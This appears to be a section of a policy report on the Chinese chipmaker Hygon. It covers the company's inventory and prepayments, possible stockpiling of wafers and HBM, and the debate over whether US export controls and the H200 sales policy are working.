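Hygon has been building up its inventory. At the end of 2025 it held 6.41 billion yuan of inventory, slightly more than the 6.06 billion that all the products it sold that year had cost Hygon. Most of the increase came in 2024, when inventory grew by 4.45 billion yuan, compared with 1.11 billion in 2025, according to the notes to its accounts. Subtracting those increases and allowing for write-downs gives only about 1.1 billion yuan of inventory at the end of 2023.

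Hygon's low inventory at the end of 2023 makes it unlikely that the company has relied on a huge stock of wafers ordered abroad before the October 2022 rule. A reserve of that size should have appeared in its year-end accounts. If Hygon has a large stockpile, it built most of it in 2024 or later, when foreign foundries already needed a licence to supply it.

The timing of the 2024 increase suggests that Hygon may have been stockpiling HBM, because Chinese companies were buying it in bulk that year. But some of the increase came from unsold processors. Hygon sold only about 75% as many processors as it made in 2024. If the unsold ones cost as much to make as the others, they account for roughly 1.1 billion yuan, or a quarter of the increase. The other three-quarters would mostly be materials and unfinished chips, possibly including wafers, dies and memory.

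In 2025 Hygon sold almost exactly as many processors as it made, so it wasn't running down a reserve of finished chips. Some of the dies in those processors could still have come from wafers bought a year or more earlier.

Even so, this much inventory is not far outside normal planning for a company growing this fast. Hygon says it usually plans production six months ahead and prepares wafers and other materials in advance. If its costs grow by 60% in 2026, roughly in line with its revenue, the inventory it held at the start of the year would last about eight months. Hygon also reports that materials became considerably more expensive in 2025, so part of the increase in the inventory's value may reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

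The best evidence of deliberate stockpiling is Hygon's prepayments, the money it has paid suppliers for goods it has not yet received. These rose 133% in 2025 to 2.89 billion yuan, which Hygon attributes to long purchasing times and a further increase in "strategic" stocking. The notes show that almost none of this money went to related companies. They also show that Hygon paid in advance for production capacity and got 207 million yuan of that money back in 2025, up from 51 million in 2024. The refunds could mean that a supplier returned deposits as it delivered the goods, or that Hygon never got the capacity it wanted.

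These lines, like Hygon's sales tables, do not separate CPUs from DCUs, so the prepayments could be for CPU wafers, HBM, packaging materials or all three.

Hygon's summary of its 2026 interim report gives neither inventory nor prepayments. Operations used 428 million yuan in cash in the first half, compared with an inflow of 2.18 billion a year earlier, even though profit rose by half. From April 2025 to June 2026, operations used about 850 million yuan in cash while Hygon reported a profit in every quarter. Further stockpiling could explain this, but so could customers paying slowly, and the money customers owed Hygon had already risen 77% in 2025. Total assets grew only 1% in the first half of 2026, so Hygon must have funded any large addition to its stockpiles mostly from cash or other assets it already had.

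## What Hygon's growth shows about the limits of controls

Hygon has found enough wafers and memory to keep growing, seven years after the US government put it on the Entity List. Whether this counts against the controls depends on what they are for. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, note that the US government has never made clear whether it wants to cap China's capabilities, slow their growth or merely influence how they develop. There are at least three standards for judging the controls:

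- Stopping a named company: the controls work if Hygon can no longer develop and sell competitive chips.
- Limiting China's total computing power: the controls work if China has much less of it than it would otherwise have, whichever companies make the chips.
- Preventing a domestic industry: the controls work if Chinese companies cannot design and make AI chips in large numbers without foreign help.

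The controls have not stopped Hygon. *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the company presented new accelerators and a server CPU with up to 128 cores and 512 threads in June 2026. The CPU runs four threads per core, twice as many as the original Zen design that Hygon licensed from AMD, so Hygon has done more than reuse that design.

Hygon's accelerators provide only about 1% of China's total computing power, which is too little to show that the controls have failed to limit that total. This small share isn't good evidence that the controls have worked either, since Hygon might have concentrated on CPUs anyway.

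Hygon's record suggests that, of all their aims, the controls have been least successful at preventing a domestic chip industry. The company designs accelerators, probably has its newest ones made in China, and sells them to Chinese customers. But Chinese chip factories still rely on foreign machines, and the memory Hygon uses may be foreign too. Indigenization, the replacement of foreign chips, tools and software with Chinese ones, has gone much further in design than in manufacturing.

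### The late-transfer argument

One criticism of the controls is that the US government acted too late. This is correct for Hygon's CPUs, because the government listed Hygon three years after AMD announced the licence, when the processor design was already in Chengdu.

The AMD licence explains much less about China's AI chips, because it covered CPUs rather than accelerators. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon all shipped more AI cards than Hygon in 2025, and none of them was part of the AMD deal. The licence probably helped Hygon's DCUs indirectly, by giving the company experienced engineers and CPU revenue to fund their development.

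Blocking the deal would still have left China with at least one other way to get a good CPU. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, point out that the US government had stopped various AMD and Intel CPU deals with China but had not managed to stop those with Arm, the British company whose designs Huawei used.

The delay in imposing controls mattered more for chipmaking tools. Gregory Allen gives two examples in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen's sources said that before the Dutch government restricted exports of Dutch lithography machines in 2023, SMIC had bought enough of them to make 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nanometres and below. SMIC also obtained US-built equipment from other Chinese companies, which had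 bought it legally after saying they would make only less advanced chips.

If SMIC makes Hygon's chips, these gaps probably matter more to Hygon's accelerators today than the AMD licence does.

### The survival argument

Hygon's revenue rose 57% in 2025, but this doesn't prove that the Entity List is ineffective. The listing restricts what Hygon can buy but doesn't stop it from selling in China. Most of the revenue also came from CPUs, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean that Hygon sold many more AI chips.

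Huawei's history shows that a company can survive a control that seriously damages it. Allen recounts this history in an earlier CSIS paper, *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. The US government cut Huawei off from foreign foundries in 2020, and the company's revenue fell 28.5% the next year. Early in 2023, Huawei hoped to sell 30 million phones, compared with the 240 million it sold in 2019. Later that year, it returned to the 5G phone market with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC.

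Hygon came under a similar foundry restriction only in October 2022, when SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips. Judging by these dates, Hygon may have suffered less than Huawei because it lost access to foreign foundries just as a Chinese alternative was appearing.

The survival argument also lacks a comparison, because nobody knows how many DCUs Hygon would have sold with unrestricted access to TSMC and Korean memory. It could easily have sold several times as many, in which case the controls have limited Hygon without stopping it.

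### The protected-market argument

A more serious criticism is that the controls backfired by removing Nvidia from the market and leaving its customers to Chinese companies. Nvidia's share of the AI cards shipped in China fell to 55% in 2025, while Chinese companies reached 41%, according to IDC figures in Khaleej Times. Cao writes that Hygon and Moore Threads are rushing to meet the demand that the US controls left unmet.

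The controls contributed to Hygon's growth. Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China in 2024, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 report by the German research institute MERICS. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export them to China, with a presumption that applications would be denied. Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia chips have a reason to try Hygon's.

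But the argument doesn't work for CPUs, Hygon's main business. US rules still let Intel and AMD sell ordinary server CPUs to most Chinese customers. If Hygon's CPU market is protected, that is mainly because of Chinese purchasing policy. China's Xinchuang programme aims to move government and state-linked buyers to domestic information technology. Hygon is well placed to benefit because its x86 chips can run software written for Intel and AMD processors.

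China's government also wanted self-sufficiency long before the US restricted AI chips. In 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund, which spent 139 billion yuan in its first phase and had 204 billion for its second, according to MERICS. Before the 2022 controls, the Communist Party's Central Office had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to eliminate foreign technology within three years.

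That order complicates the claim that controls always help Chinese chipmakers. Allen reports that Huawei was preparing to take advantage of it with a 7-nanometre AI accelerator that TSMC would make in 2020. US export controls on Huawei prevented this, which protected Nvidia's position in China.

The controls did make self-sufficiency more urgent. Allen argues in a 2023 paper that chips had been a priority of Chinese industrial policy, and became a national security priority after the US restricted the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019. Chinese purchasing rules shut out foreign chips, but US restrictions gave officials a strong reason to tighten those rules, so it is hard to separate the two causes completely.

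Those rules now reach well beyond office computers. In MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, Wendy Chang describes a systematic effort to make companies "use domestic", including cheaper electricity for data centres that run less efficient Chinese chips. Khaleej Times reports that many of the AI computing centres local governments backed in 2025 also came with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese".

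Hygon has at least one commercial cloud customer. In August 2026 the cloud company UCloud began offering servers with Hygon's Tianxi accelerators to the public. TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026) describes this as reportedly the first large-scale public-cloud deployment of the series. Neither company disclosed the number of chips, and it isn't clear whether UCloud would have chosen them if it could have bought Nvidia's freely.

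Protecting the market does not immediately increase the supply of chips. Chang calls the policy a "giant bet" and notes that Chinese AI chip companies all depend on SMIC, whose expected output is a fraction of domestic demand. Extra customers give Hygon money for research and prepayments, but SMIC's output still limits how many chips it can sell. Hygon may also gain less from the protection than Cambricon and Huawei, which analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect to be the biggest winners.

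### The case that the controls are working

Defenders of the controls look at China's whole supply of AI chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, argues that these chips are too few and too weak to compete. In December 2025, McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The best US chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the plans implied they would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

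McGuire then multiplied each chip's power by the number the company might make. Even on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it would produce only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 2% in the second. McGuire's main estimate for 2026 was 1 million chips. Epoch AI later projected 1.5 million, which is between the main and generous estimates, so this part of the argument has held up well.

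The claim about quality may be becoming outdated. McGuire expected Huawei would not have a chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. By November 2026 Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, had reported that its Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). A company can choose measures on which its chip does well. Iluvatar also shipped only 3% of the Chinese companies' cards in 2025, so the result challenges McGuire on quality much more than on quantity.

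The US House Select Committee on the CCP focuses on what Chinese companies still need from abroad. Its 2026 report says that Chinese designers depend on chip design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign toolmakers. Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment used in China rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, but the committee concludes that China could not have a competitive AI industry without foreign tools, memory, computing power and model capabilities.

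The committee overstates the weakness of Chinese manufacturing when it says that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips at production volume. SMIC has made 7-nanometre processors for millions of Huawei phones. The statement is more defensible if "advanced" means 5-nanometre chips, which the committee says China cannot make at scale. The committee attributes this inability to an early and complete ban on the most advanced lithography machines, and it wants similar countrywide limits on other essential tools.

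Allen is less optimistic. He argues that controls can at best slow China, and that even very aggressive ones are unlikely to give the US a lead of more than a year or two. But he also thinks that without controls, China might already be ahead in AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, lent this some support in 2024 when he said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

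The right way to judge China's total computing power is to compare it with what China would have had without controls. No one can observe that alternative, so people can look at the same chip counts and disagree about whether the policy works.

People who claim that the controls have failed often start from a 2023 SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Ahmad and Xie. The three did write plainly that the controls had failed, but they blamed rules that were too weak. Chinese factories could buy almost any tool by saying it was for 28-nanometre chips, and then use it for 7-nanometre ones. Patel, Ahmad and Xie called for much broader restrictions, so their article supports tightening the controls rather than abandoning them.

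Patel and colleagues calculated in 2023 that 30,000 wafers a month could yield more than 10 million H100-sized dies a year, even if half were defective. They noted that nothing yet limited China's access to HBM. The US government restricted that access in 2024, and Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI cards of all kinds in 2025. The gap between potential output and actual shipments is some evidence that tighter controls can work, although low yields at SMIC also help explain it.

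Huawei is the main example in all this work. McGuire adds figures for Cambricon, the House committee names Cambricon and Biren, and MERICS discusses several smaller designers, but none bases an argument on Hygon. The direct evidence about Hygon comes mostly from its accounts, market counts and business news.

The conclusions about manufacturing apply better to Hygon than those about chip performance. If SMIC makes Hygon's chips, Hygon faces the same technological limits as Huawei and has a weaker claim on SMIC's capacity. MERICS says Huawei has access to up to 70% of that capacity, and Allen's sources believed Huawei could restrict what its rivals received. However, Huawei's product plans can't be used to predict how fast Hygon's next DCU will be.

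### The dispute over Nvidia's H200

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A rule issued in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case decisions and capped the volume. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that China could buy the equivalent of 890,000 H200s. It projected that Chinese factories would make only 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, though it based that number on forecasts for Huawei and did not count Hygon separately.

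Supporters of H200 sales to China argue that refusing to sell leaves the market to Chinese companies. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If they are right, the sales should take customers away from companies such as Hygon.

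Sales of Nvidia's H200 in China might take a few customers from Hygon. The H200's rated speed is about the same as an H100's and far above that of Hygon's average chip, and it comes with Nvidia's software. A private cloud company that could buy either an H200 or a Hygon chip would probably choose the H200 for training large models.

But most of Hygon's business would be fairly safe. Its CPUs don't compete with the H200, and state buyers under pressure to choose Chinese chips would not be free to switch. Hygon also sold nearly every processor it made in 2025. AI chips are in short supply, so it could probably find another buyer for any DCUs a cloud company no longer wanted.

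H200 imports could increase demand for Chinese chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese officials made some import approvals conditional on also buying domestic chips, in a 70:30 ratio. They conclude that the sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without changing China's drive to replace foreign chips with its own. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, described the policy similarly, saying "the purpose of importing is to catch up better."

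This makes the case against the sales stronger than the case for them, at least on computing power. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make on its own in any year before 2028 or 2029. The House committee adds that these chips use scarce memory and packaging capacity that could supply American buyers.

In practice China's government kept most of the chips out. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while roughly 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.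 The chips in Hong Kong alone have more than 22 times the computing power of all the accelerators in ChinaTalk's count for Hygon.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. China's import restrictions are an obvious explanation, but the new export rules that the US government issued the day before may also have contributed.

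China has now restricted better chips as well as the H20, which appears to weaken McGuire's earlier view that its refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better ones. Events fit more closely with CNAS's view that unclear import rules help Chinese producers grow by keeping demand uncertain, and leave China free to cut off US chips once it no longer needs them.

The episode also weakens the protected-market argument, because China's government kept the Chinese market mostly closed to Nvidia when the US government partly reopened it. It does not show whether freely available H200s would hurt Hygon. Hygon's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when the first H200s arrived, but too few had reached the mainland to explain the slowdown.
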